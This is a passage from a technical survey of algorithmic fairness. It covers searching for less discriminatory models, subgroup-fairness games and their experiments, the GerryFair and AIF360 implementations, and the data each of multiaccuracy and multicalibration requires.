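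They also show that when the features vary smoothly enough, an algorithm that randomizes for a noticeable share of people is never at the edge of the achievable set. Randomizing is useful when H is small or when many applicants have identical files, as in the four-cell example. Among all possible algorithms on rich data, some deterministic rule does at least as well as any randomized one.

### How long a firm should keep searching

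Many firms would search for a fairer model by retraining. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so repeating it yields models with similar accuracy but different disparities. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on Adult, a census data set for predicting income, and kept the one with the smallest disparity out of 100. On new data, this cut the gap in selection rates by 4.5 points for decision trees and by about 1 point for random forests, whose utility also rose. Logistic regressions lost some utility. On a small German credit data set, the gains were not statistically significant.

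However many models a firm has trained, someone can ask it to train one more, and regulators have given little guidance on when it can stop. The housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a firm stop when the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it.

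The firm doesn't know the expected gain, so they bound it by the product of two numbers. One is the chance that the next model beats the best so far. With 95% confidence, after t models (t ≥ 2) this chance is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The expected gain from one more model also depends on the size of any improvement, which can't exceed the current best disparity because the measure has a minimum of zero. Suppose that disparity is 0.10. After 100 models, the chance that the next one improves on it is at most 7.4%, so the expected gain is at most 0.0074. After 1,000 models, the chance is at most about 1% and the expected gain at most about 0.001. These bounds hold for every number of models at once, so the firm can check them after each model and stop whenever it likes.

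The guarantee requires the firm to fix the training procedure in advance and draw models independently. Because the firm measures disparity on finite data, the winning model appears fairer than it is. Hays and colleagues assume that this effect doesn't shrink as the search continues.

They tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three common types of model. Disparity often varied by about 20% between retrained models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the true gain from training another was a few hundredths of a percent or less. The rule typically trained tens more models than necessary, and it did worse on the mortgage data and with logistic regression. At their estimate of $0.00004 per model, the extra training cost almost nothing. They used samples of 3,000 people and expect less variation and higher costs on real lenders' much larger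 data sets.

The bound applies only to the next model from one training procedure. If that procedure returns the same model every time, the bound will eventually show, correctly, that more retraining is pointless, even if H contains a fairer model.

### Comparing the claims

These methods differ in which alternatives they cover and in what a negative result depends on.

| Method | Alternatives covered | What "a fairer model exists" rests on | What "no fairer model exists" rests on |
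|---|---|---|---|
| Game with a loss limit (Coston and colleagues) | All mixtures over H | A mixture that anyone can check on new data | Training that finds the best classifier in H |
| Sample-splitting test (Auerbach and colleagues) | Any class the analyst specifies | A candidate that passes on held-out data | The method doesn't support this claim |
| Frontier test (Liu and Molinari) | All algorithms on the given features | Rejecting the hypothesis that no alternative exists | Only a failure to reject, which is weak evidence |
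| Stopping rule (Hays and colleagues) | Models that one training procedure produces | The best model found so far | Independent retraining, and only for gains above the firm's threshold |

If the fairness and accuracy measures stay the same, a fairer model found in one set of alternatives also exists in any larger set containing it, and if a set has no fairer model, neither does any smaller set within it. A fairer model found by a few rounds of retraining therefore disproves the claim that no algorithm on the same features is fairer. If retraining stops helping, a mixture over H might still do better. In the COMPAS audit, the logistic regressions with smaller gaps remain alternatives in any larger class the auditor considers.

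## Experiments on real data

The COMPAS audit compared only two racial groups. The main evidence about the game with a rich subgroup class comes from the follow-up study of August 2018, in which Kearns and colleagues ran fictitious play on four data sets. They tested whether it converges, how much accuracy is lost by imposing fairness, and whether constraints on a few broad groups would have been enough.

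| Data set | Rows | Protected attributes | Outcome to predict | Error of the best constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18, on race | High rate of violent crime | 30% |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4: race, income, age, gender | Passing the bar exam | 49% |
| Student | 396 | 5, including age, gender and alcohol use | Course performance | 47% |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3: age, race, gender | Income of $50,000 or more | 50% |

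The learner chose among linear threshold rules on all the features, and the auditor chose among linear threshold rules on the protected attributes. Both used the regression heuristic in place of an oracle. The fairness measure was the false positive rate, and C was 10 throughout.

The Law School and Adult data sets are random subsamples with roughly equal numbers of each outcome, because one outcome dominates the much larger full data sets. The error rates on these two therefore apply to an artificially balanced population.

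The study also measured everything on its training data. The results are evidence about whether the heuristics can solve the game on a given data set, but they don't show how the classifiers would treat new people.

### Whether play settled

On the Communities and Crime and Law School datasets, the error and the worst violation levelled off after several thousand rounds. The violation usually ended close to the tolerance γ, and a looser tolerance generally gave a lower error, as the theory predicts.

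On Adult, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds, the violation was very noisy, and the error had no clear relation to γ. Student also settled less well than the first two datasets.

Kearns and colleagues think the heuristics are the likely cause. Robinson's convergence theorem assumes that both players find exact best responses, which regression doesn't guarantee. But slow convergence of fictitious play could produce similar curves, and plots of error and violation can't distinguish the two explanations.

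On Communities and Crime, runs with different tolerances γ were identical until the violation first fell below the larger tolerance. This is because, while the worst violation exceeds γ, the auditor puts its whole budget on the same subgroup regardless of γ, and γ changes the loss of every classifier by the same amount. With tolerances of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009, the mixture's violation soon came close to γ and then moved back and forth across it for a long time. With a tolerance of 0.022, just under the violation of the unconstrained classifier, the second step already pushed the violation far below γ, and the mixture took many rounds to drift back up and recover its accuracy.

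### What fairness cost in accuracy

For each data set, Kearns and colleagues recorded the mixture's error and worst violation after every round, pooled the pairs from all values of γ, and kept those that no other pair beat on both measures. This gives a trade-off curve even when the game doesn't converge. But the regression auditor measured the violations, so the selection favors rounds in which the auditor missed the worst subgroup, and the curves probably make the trade-off look a little better than it is.

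On Communities and Crime, the unconstrained classifier had an error of 0.12 and a violation of 0.026. The curve also contains a mixture with an error of 0.16 and a violation below 0.005. For a subgroup with a share of 10%, these violations correspond to gaps in false positive rates of 26 points and less than 5 points. The worst subgroup's number of false positives differed from what the overall rate would give by about 52 communities under the unconstrained classifier and by fewer than 10 under the mixture. The mixture misclassified about 80 more of the 1,994 communities.

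Reducing the violation from just under 0.005 to zero raised the error from 0.16 to about 0.21. That is at least 10 units of error per unit of violation, compared with about 2 for the earlier reduction. The equilibrium multiplier on the fairness constraint equals this ratio, so for tolerances below 0.005, a cap of 10 on the multiplier is barely high enough and may be too low.

The other curves had different shapes. Law School's was close to a straight line, so equal reductions in violation raised error by about the same amount. Adult's had both steep and flat stretches, and the same reduction in violation raised error much less on the steep ones. Student's whole curve spanned less than two percentage points of error, or fewer than eight of the 396 students.

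### Constraining only the broad groups

If fairness gerrymandering is rare in practice, constraints on single attributes might also protect intersections of those attributes. To test this, Kearns and colleagues trained linear classifiers with a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method that constrained groups defined by one attribute at a time, with continuous attributes split at the mean. They then ran the subgroup auditor on the resulting models.

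On Communities and Crime, Adult and Student, these models had much larger subgroup violations than the game's mixtures with similar error. On Communities and Crime, the difference grew as the fairness requirements became stricter. Gerrymandering therefore arose unintentionally in ordinary training.

Only on Law School did the single-attribute constraints do almost as well as the game. The small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, because Adult has only three and shows a large difference between the two methods.

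The Student result is weaker than it looks, because the difference in fairness is smaller than the possible effect of changing one prediction. The game reduced the violation to zero and added about two points of error, while single-attribute constraints got the violation no lower than 0.002 and added more than three points. With 396 students, changing one prediction can move a violation by 1/396, or about 0.0025.

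At a few points, the single-attribute models have slightly lower error and slightly lower measured subgroup violation than the game's curve. With exact oracles this could not happen, because the curve would show the best trade-off that any mixture over H can achieve. So at each of these points, either the learner's regression missed a better mixture or the auditor's regression missed a violation in the single-attribute model.

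### A brute-force check of the auditor

To find out whether the regression auditor was missing violations, Kearns and colleagues reran the game on Communities and Crime with a tolerance of zero and only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents. The game still used the regression auditor, but after each round they also computed the violation of 400 subgroups directly. Each subgroup contained the communities for which a weighted sum of the two attributes was at least zero, with the weights taken from a grid between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

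| Round | Violations across the 400 subgroups |
|---|---|
| 1 | Largest 0.028, with 245 subgroups above 0.02 |
| 7 | Direction of the disparity reversed |
| 13 | Direction reversed again |
| 37 | Noticeably flatter |
| 1,301 | All below 0.0028 |

The first classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white and few black residents. By round 7 the mixture made this mistake more often in predominantly black communities, and by round 13 the original pattern had returned. These swings, typical of fictitious play, shrank as the history of past plays grew. By round 1,301 even the worst subgroup was within about six false positives of parity.

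The grid search is good evidence that regression found the important disparities on two attributes, but it is weaker evidence for the main experiments. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves a subgroup unchanged, so the 400 grid points contain only about 240 distinct rules. All of these rules have a cutoff of zero, whereas an exhaustive search on two attributes would have to try about two million lines. With 18 attributes the auditor has far more ways to miss a disparity, and mixed-integer solvers have since found worse subgroups on census data than the regression search did.

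### One adversary for every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues left several experiments for later, including trade-off curves on test data and classifiers richer than linear rules. Recent studies have used neural networks and held-out data, but they don't train the networks by playing the original game.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, train a network against an adversary. Their standard is stricter than equal acceptance rates, because it requires the network's scores to have similar distributions inside and outside each group. The usual way to enforce this is to train a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell from a person's score whether the person belongs to the group. If it fails, the two distributions are similar. With thousands of groups, training a discriminator for each is too slow, so they use a single one:

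1. Each person gets a list with one entry per group, +1 for members and −1 for everyone else.
2. A set of weights combines the list into one number per person.
3. The discriminator tries to predict that number from the network's score.
4. The network learns to predict the outcome while making the discriminator fail. The weights and the discriminator learn to make it succeed.

If all the weight is on one group, the discriminator's success measures that group's disparity. The worst group's disparity is therefore no larger than the discriminator's best success over all weights, so reducing that best success also limits the worst group's disparity. In a check on one data set, training put nearly all the weight on a single group, much as the auditor's best response puts its whole budget on one subgroup. On an artificial data set of 65,536 people, going from 16 subgroups to 16,384 lengthened training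 by only 27%.

The learner here is a single network updated in small steps. The result is not guaranteed to be an approximate equilibrium, and it does not show what other networks could achieve.

| Data set | Rows | Possible subgroups | Subgroups present | Subgroups with at most 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 3,365 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
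| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 262,144 | 1,180 | 1,175 |

Kim and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits into training, validation and test data. Their GerryFair baseline is named after the software of Kearns and colleagues, but it is a new implementation. It trains a neural network by gradient descent, with the worst share-times-gap added to the loss as a penalty. They wrote it because the released software covers only false positive and false negative rates, and they wanted to compare acceptance rates. The baseline's results therefore test the share-times-gap measure with a neural network, not the game.

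On Adult and Dutch, the adversarial method, the GerryFair-style penalty and a penalty on single-attribute gaps performed similarly. On CivilComments, the single-attribute penalty did worse than the other two on subgroups. On Communities and Crime, the adversarial method beat the single-attribute penalty on both subgroups and broad groups, but beat the GerryFair-style penalty only on broad groups.

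The new implementation is weak on broad groups because its penalty covers only the finest cells, in which every attribute has a fixed value. Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with four cells of 10 people, two with an acceptance rate of 90% and two with 10%. Each cell has a violation of 0.1. The two cells with high rates together form a broad group with half of the population and a violation of 0.2, which the penalty doesn't cover. The subgroup classes in the original game include such groups, because a conjunction can leave attributes out, so its auditor could find the larger violation. On Communities and Crime, only five cells contain more than 1% of the data, so the violation of any other cell can't exceed 0.01 whatever the network does.

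In a further experiment, whose measure is close to the one from 2018, Kim and colleagues adapted their method to false positive and true positive rates on Adult. The worst cell's violation for false positives, with shares taken among people with negative labels, fell from 0.0284 to 0.0004, and accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.4%. Always predicting a low income is about 75% accurate, so the network lost roughly half of its advantage over a constant classifier. FairICP, a rival method, had the same accuracy and a violation of 0.0043.

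Subgroup size also limits the gains on test data, whichever training method is used. When Kim and colleagues sorted subgroups by size, the large ones reliably received more equal treatment than they did from an unconstrained network. For the smallest ones, the improvement was around zero or negative and varied widely.

### Penalizing only well-supported gaps

The method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* penalizes a network mainly for subgroup gaps larger than about 1.96 times their estimated standard error, which are too large to attribute to sampling noise. A small extra term applies to every subgroup and keeps the training going when the gaps are close to that threshold.

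The experiments compare the true positive rate of each subgroup with that of everyone else. The score averages the unexplained part of this gap over all subgroups, while the game's measure uses only the worst subgroup and weights it by share. To compare methods, the researchers took the settings that at least halved the score relative to an unconstrained network and reported the lowest log loss among them. Log loss measures how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.693.

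| Data set | Training rows | Subgroups | Significance-aware method | Penalty on all squared gaps | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 0.383 | 0.411 | Target missed |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 | Target missed |
| German credit | 500 | 32 | 0.535 | 0.536 | Target missed |
| Taiwan credit | 15,000 | 285 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.626 |
| Public health coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

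The significance-aware method had the lowest log loss on all five datasets, but its lead over the squared-gap penalty was large only on Adult, where the average subgroup had about 20 people in the training data. The researchers chose each method's setting by its test results, so the reported results are somewhat too favorable for every method.

Exponentiated gradient is the version of the game in which the auditor keeps a penalty weight for each group on a short list. It performed poorly. On Adult, even its best setting scored 0.034, worse than the unconstrained network's 0.020. But it did not use the same neural network as the methods in the two columns before it, and log loss penalizes a mixture of a few yes/no classifiers because it can produce only a few distinct probabilities. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the game, and the study did not include the version in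 which an auditor searches a rich subgroup class.

On German credit, an unconstrained network had on average only 0.3 statistically significant violations among 31 subgroups. At a high fairness weight, removing the significance threshold made the network correct for noise, which raised its log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, no better than a coin flip.

An experiment on artificial data bears more directly on the 2018 results. The researchers planted a 15-point gap in several subgroups, twelve of which had only about six members with positive labels. Penalizing all squared gaps reduced the average measured gap in these twelve by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on the test data. At a similar log loss, the significance-aware method reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 on the test data. In tiny groups, fairness gains can therefore shrink by more than half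 from training to test data. The game of Kearns and colleagues partly protects against this by weighting each gap by the subgroup's share, but in a data set as small as Student, even a few people are a noticeable share.

Ignoring unconfirmed gaps also means missing some real ones. The significance test detected the planted 15-point gap in about 9% of trials for groups designed to have 5 members with positive labels, and in about 95% for groups designed to have 120. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating an unconfirmed gap as unresolved and, where there is reason to suspect harm, looking for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works.

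### The software

Kearns and colleagues released their code as the Algowatch Project's *GerryFair*, together with the data sets from the 2018 study. It trains and audits classifiers for subgroup fairness in false positive or false negative rates, where linear threshold rules define the subgroups. The learner can be any binary classifier from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, so a developer can try richer classes than the linear rules used in the experiments.

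AIF360, IBM's toolkit of fairness methods, contains its own version of the algorithm. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardized descriptions of bias mitigation methods, lists it as version 0.6.1 with an open-source Apache licence. The AIF360 documentation lists statistical parity as a supported measure, but Kim and colleagues found that the released package handles only the two error rates. A developer who needs equal acceptance rates should test that option before relying on it.

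The default settings are a bigger problem. AIF360 stops after 10 rounds unless the user changes the limit. In the brute-force experiment, the disparity had reversed direction by round 7 and again by round 13, so a run with the default limit can end while the disparity is still swinging. *demo gerryfair.ipynb*, a demonstration notebook for the toolkit, uses 500 rounds and includes a warning that this is an order of magnitude fewer than the 2018 experiments needed. It also sets C to 100 and γ to 0.005. With a cap of 100, even an exact equilibrium guarantees only that the violation is at most 0.015 under the theorem, which is three times the notebook's tolerance.

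## Games with other test functions

In the games so far, the auditor named a subgroup and a direction, and the payoff penalized a gap between two rates. The same construction works if the auditor instead chooses a function that assigns each person a weight, and the payoff is the weighted average of the learner's errors. Researchers have worked out three such games in detail, for worst-group error, multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

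### Worst-group error

A learner can satisfy a parity constraint by treating the better-off group worse. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, object that this can leave no one better off, for example when a model predicts which children are at risk of harm and nearly all the families it covers are disadvantaged. They instead minimize the highest error rate of any group.

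The auditor divides a total weight of 1 among K groups, and the payoff is the weighted average of their error rates. After each round, the auditor multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × its error rate), so weight moves toward the groups that the latest classifier serves worst. The learner best-responds with one weighted training run, and the auditor's regret falls below ε after

T = ln K / (2ε²)

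rounds. For 10 groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 460. For a million subgroups it is about 2,800.

Suppose H consists of two classifiers, one that errs on 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and another that errs on 30% of A and 20% of B. With equal weight on the groups, both have a weighted error of 25%. A mixture's worst-group error is at least its weighted average, so no mixture over H has a worst-group error below 25%. Using the first classifier a quarter of the time and the second otherwise gives an error of exactly 25% on both groups. In general, a near-equilibrium certifies that no mixture over H has a worst-group error more than ε below that of the learner's mixture.

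Suppose H also contains a classifier that errs on 5% of A and 20% of B, and that no classifier in H does better on B. The learner in the worst-group game picks this classifier. Requiring equal error rates would raise A's error to at least 20% without helping B.

Group errors are not weighted by the group's share of the population, so a 1% minority counts as much as the majority. But errors are harder to estimate when a group is small. The difference between a group's error on the sample and in the population is of order √((VC(H) × log n + log(K/δ)) / n), where n is the number of samples in the smallest group.

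Diana and colleagues also let the developer set a limit γ on every group's error and minimize overall error subject to that limit. This requires Lagrange multipliers again, and the bound on the number of rounds rises to (1/ε² + 2K)² / (4ε²), or about 18 million in the example with 10 groups. Their theory fits linear regression exactly, because weighted least squares can be solved exactly and efficiently. Squared error is also convex, so averaging the coefficients of all the models gives a single linear model that does at least as well on every group as the mixture. For classification they use heuristics, so the certificate about H depends on how well those heuristics work.

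### Multiaccuracy

In the other two games, the learner outputs a score p(x) between 0 and 1, such as an applicant's probability of repaying a loan. Multiaccuracy requires, for every subgroup g in G,

share(g) × |average score in g − average outcome in g| ≤ ε

Whether a person belongs to g doesn't depend on the predictor, so this condition fits the earlier Lagrangian. The auditor's search is again a cost-sensitive classification problem, where the cost of including a person is their score minus their outcome.

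The learner can reply by correcting the subgroup's average error. If the scores of black women are 8 points too low on average, it adds 8 points to all of them. Correcting an average error of δ lowers the mean squared error over the whole population by share × δ², where share is the subgroup's share of the population. If the violation, share × δ, was above ε, the reduction is more than ε². Mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so the learner needs fewer than 1/ε² corrections, or 400 for ε = 0.05.

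Noarov and Roth prove a general bound on how much data is needed for tests that weight each person's error by a function of their features and score. For a finite family A of such tests, about log|A| / ε² data points are enough, and the resulting predictor is deterministic. Multiaccuracy is the case where the weights ignore the score. With a million subgroups and ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 35,000 people, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

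Passing an audit of average error is a weak guarantee because errors within a subgroup can cancel. Suppose every black woman has a 50% chance of repaying, and a lender scores half of them at 20% and the other half at 80%. The average score is right, so the lender passes, although every score is 30 percentage points off. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), which audits the average error within groups of similar people, uses that average only for screening.

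### Multicalibration as a game with many objectives

To detect the lender's miscalibrated scores, the auditor must name a range of scores as well as a subgroup. Black women with scores near 80% make up 1/8 of the population, and their scores are 30 points too high, so the violation is 1/8 × 0.30 = 0.0375. Multicalibration requires this product to be small for every subgroup and every score range.

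Calibration is normally a conditional statement: among people with a score of 80%, 80% should repay. The learner decides who is in that set, whereas the earlier Lagrangian needs events that do not depend on the predictor. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, avoid the problem by averaging over the whole population and moving the condition into the loss. For a subgroup g, a score range v and a direction s, which is +1 for scores that are too high and −1 for scores that are too low, the loss on a person with features x and outcome y is

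1/2 + (s/2) × [p(x) − y] if x is in g and p(x) is in v, and 1/2 otherwise

The loss is not divided by the number of people in the range, so a mixture's loss is the average of its members' losses, as a zero-sum game requires. Haghtalab and colleagues treat each triple of subgroup, range and direction as one objective, and the learner tries to minimize its largest loss over these objectives. With two directions, a million subgroups and ten score ranges give 20 million objectives.

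The value of this game is known in advance to be 1/2. Objectives come in opposite pairs whose losses add up to 1, so the worst loss is always at least 1/2. A predictor that gave everyone their true probability would have a loss of exactly 1/2 on every objective. Zero violation is therefore possible, although the learner doesn't have access to the true probabilities.

### The learner needs no oracle over H

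In the parity game the learner had to search H, because a linear rule or a tree can't change its decision on one kind of person without affecting others. Here the learner can use any function of the features, so it updates each kind of person separately. If the auditor objects that scores between 70% and 80% are too high for black women, the learner lowers exactly those scores.

Haghtalab and colleagues do this by running a separate copy of Freund and Schapire's weighting method for every possible feature vector. Each copy checks the score range against the current score, which makes the loss linear in the new score. With k possible outcomes, the learner's regret after T rounds, measured against the game's value of 1/2, is at most 2√(T ln k). The bound holds for any distribution of people and doesn't grow with the number of feature vectors. The learner uses no data, because only the auditor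 looks at outcomes. It also doesn't store a score for every feature vector, since a program can score a new applicant by replaying the list of objections.

For yes/no outcomes, the bound implies that the auditor finds an average violation of at most 4√(ln 2 / T) over T rounds. The auditor can therefore find a violation above ε in every round for at most 16 ln 2 / ε² rounds, or about 4,400 for ε = 0.05.

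What the game produces depends on how the auditor plays:

| Auditor's play | Output | Searches of G | Data points, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a weight on every objective and adjusts it after each round | A mixture of all the rounds' predictors | None, but the auditor must list every subgroup | log\|G\| / ε² |
| Best-responds to the learner's current predictor | One deterministic predictor | About 1/ε² | log\|G\| / ε³ |

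With the first schedule, the auditor needs only one new data point per round, and the averaging argument for repeated play applies. With the second, the auditor reports the worst violation of each round's predictor. If these violations average at most ε, at least one predictor has a worst violation of at most ε, and a fresh sample is enough to identify one nearly as good. The extra data is needed because the auditor repeatedly searches the same sample for flaws in predictors that earlier searches helped to shape. Selecting one predictor this way doesn't work for parity in the four-cell example, where no single classifier in H is both within the tolerance and as accurate as the best mixture.

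The deterministic predictor also has a stronger guarantee than a mixture. Haghtalab and colleagues consider two equally common kinds of people, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. One predictor scores them 0 and 0.5, and another scores them 0.5 and 1. An even mixture is perfectly calibrated, because half of the people with a score of 0.5 have outcome 1. But the first predictor gives that score only to people with outcome 1, and the second only to people with outcome 0. Noarov and Roth give a similar example in which the mixture has no calibration error, but fixing one of its possible scores for each input always leaves a total error of at least 1/6.

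### How much data multicalibration needs

Haghtalab and colleagues limit the violation in each score range separately, while most of the 2026 results add up the violations over all ranges. With about 1/ε ranges, a total of ε allows each range only about ε², so a requirement of 1/ε² data points becomes 1/ε⁴. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) makes this conversion for several earlier methods, then determines how many data points are needed when the number of subgroups grows polynomially with 1/ε. About 1/ε³ are necessary, even for randomized predictors, and Noarov and Roth later reached this rate with a deterministic predictor.

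The lower bound uses about 1/ε kinds of people and a small family of subgroups chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must be nearly right about every kind's outcome probability. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. If the number of subgroups stays fixed as ε shrinks, about 1/ε² data points are enough, because the developer can use the average outcome for each combination of subgroup memberships.

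Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a standard between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It requires multiaccuracy on the subgroups but calibration only over the whole population. It can replace multicalibration in several applications, including training one predictor for many different loss functions. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors and assumes that the number of subgroups is polynomial in 1/ε.

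| Requirement | Data points needed | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration over the whole population | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, either kind of predictor | 1/ε³ | 1,000,000 |

Randomization helps in the third row because it reduces the error from rounding scores. Rounding to a grid of m values ordinarily adds an error of about 1/m, and learning to predict on that grid from n data points adds about √(m/n). Choosing m to balance the two gives a total error of n^(−1/3). Lu and colleagues round each score up or down at random so that its average equals the original score, and they place grid points more densely where there are more people. The rounding errors of neighbouring intervals then nearly cancel,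 leaving about 1/m², and the total error falls to n^(−2/5). Their deterministic method, unlike the randomized one, can take exponential time.

These rates assume that the learner can list the subgroups or a representative sample of them. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies learners that can only call a training procedure that finds the best-fitting subgroup. For a family of VC dimension d, about d/ε³ data points are enough for such a learner. Once d is at least about 1/ε, no such learner limited to polynomially many calls can do better. A learner that can list the family needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 data points without listing and 11,000 with it, again ignoring constants.

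Okoroafor also shows that checking a finished predictor can be harder than training one. A subgroup's total violation is the sum of its absolute errors over all m score values, and the errors may differ in sign. To find the worst subgroup, an auditor can run one search for each pattern of signs, which means about a million searches for 20 score values. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can closely approximate the answer for every family, including families on which training is fast. Auditing for parity, by contrast, is equivalent to a learning problem. A regulator can instead check swap multicalibration, a stricter standard that lets the auditor name a different subgroup for each score value. This takes only two searches per value, or 40 for 20 values.

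Multicalibration can cover quantities other than the average outcome. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), it requires about 1/ε⁴ data points for quantities with two levels and 1/ε⁵ for those with three.

### Use at Meta and on language models

Meta uses multicalibration in hundreds of production models. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which trains a set of small decision trees to correct an existing model's scores. The trees can split on the features and on the current score, so each branch corresponds to a subgroup and a score range, and nobody has to list subgroups beforehand. Correcting some scores can make others worse, so the program repeats the process on the new scores until the loss on held-out data stops falling.

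The method did significantly better than Platt scaling, which fits one correction curve for everybody, on 24 of the 27 models tested live. In offline tests on 120 models, it lowered log loss for 88.7% of them. Some of the rest got worse. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of these and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

These production results measure performance over each model's whole test set. To assess subgroups, Tax and colleagues used 11 public data sets and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any subgroup. Their method reduced this measure by 56% on average. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4%, or by 36% when the test covered only the short list of subgroups the algorithm had been given.

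Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, predict whether a language model's answer is correct. On a set of computer security answers, a score multicalibrated by topic had an average confidence of 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% otherwise, at nearly the same confidence. The auditor's original family did not contain these subgroups. Adding subgroups based on the reasoning reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, with similar calibration across topics.

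The finished predictor may be multicalibrated on a different family of functions from the one the auditor searches during training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) distinguishes these two families, which earlier analyses often assumed to be the same.

### A trade-off within a class or a predictor for any data

| Game | Learner's options | Best achievable result | What a near-equilibrium proves |
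|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mixtures over H | OPT, unknown beforehand | No fair mixture over H has a much lower error |
| Worst-group error | Mixtures over H | Unknown beforehand | No mixture over H does much better on its worst group |
| Multiaccuracy | Any function of the features | Zero violation | Average scores are nearly right in every subgroup |
| Multicalibration | Any function of the features | Zero violation | Average scores are nearly right in every subgroup and score range |

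The true probabilities pass every calibration test on any data distribution, so fairness to one subgroup never requires less accuracy on another. A multicalibration violation shows only that the predictor needs more data or more training. The game therefore has no trade-off to measure and gives no lower bound on the error of the models in a class.

This changes if the predictor can't see who belongs to which subgroup, for example because a law forbids lenders to use race and sex. Suppose that black men and white women have positive labels in the four-cell population, and that the other features reveal nothing about race, sex or the label. Everyone must then get the same score, and the best choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for each intersection, a violation of 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125. Haghtalab and colleagues handle such cases by comparing the predictor with the smallest worst-subgroup average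 error that any function of the visible features can achieve. Their game gets within ε of that benchmark with about 1/ε² searches.

If the predictor sees race and sex, it can score black men and white women 1 and everyone else 0. These scores match every label, so they pass the multicalibration test on every subgroup. But the classifier that uses them as its decisions is the gerrymandered one, which fails statistical parity.
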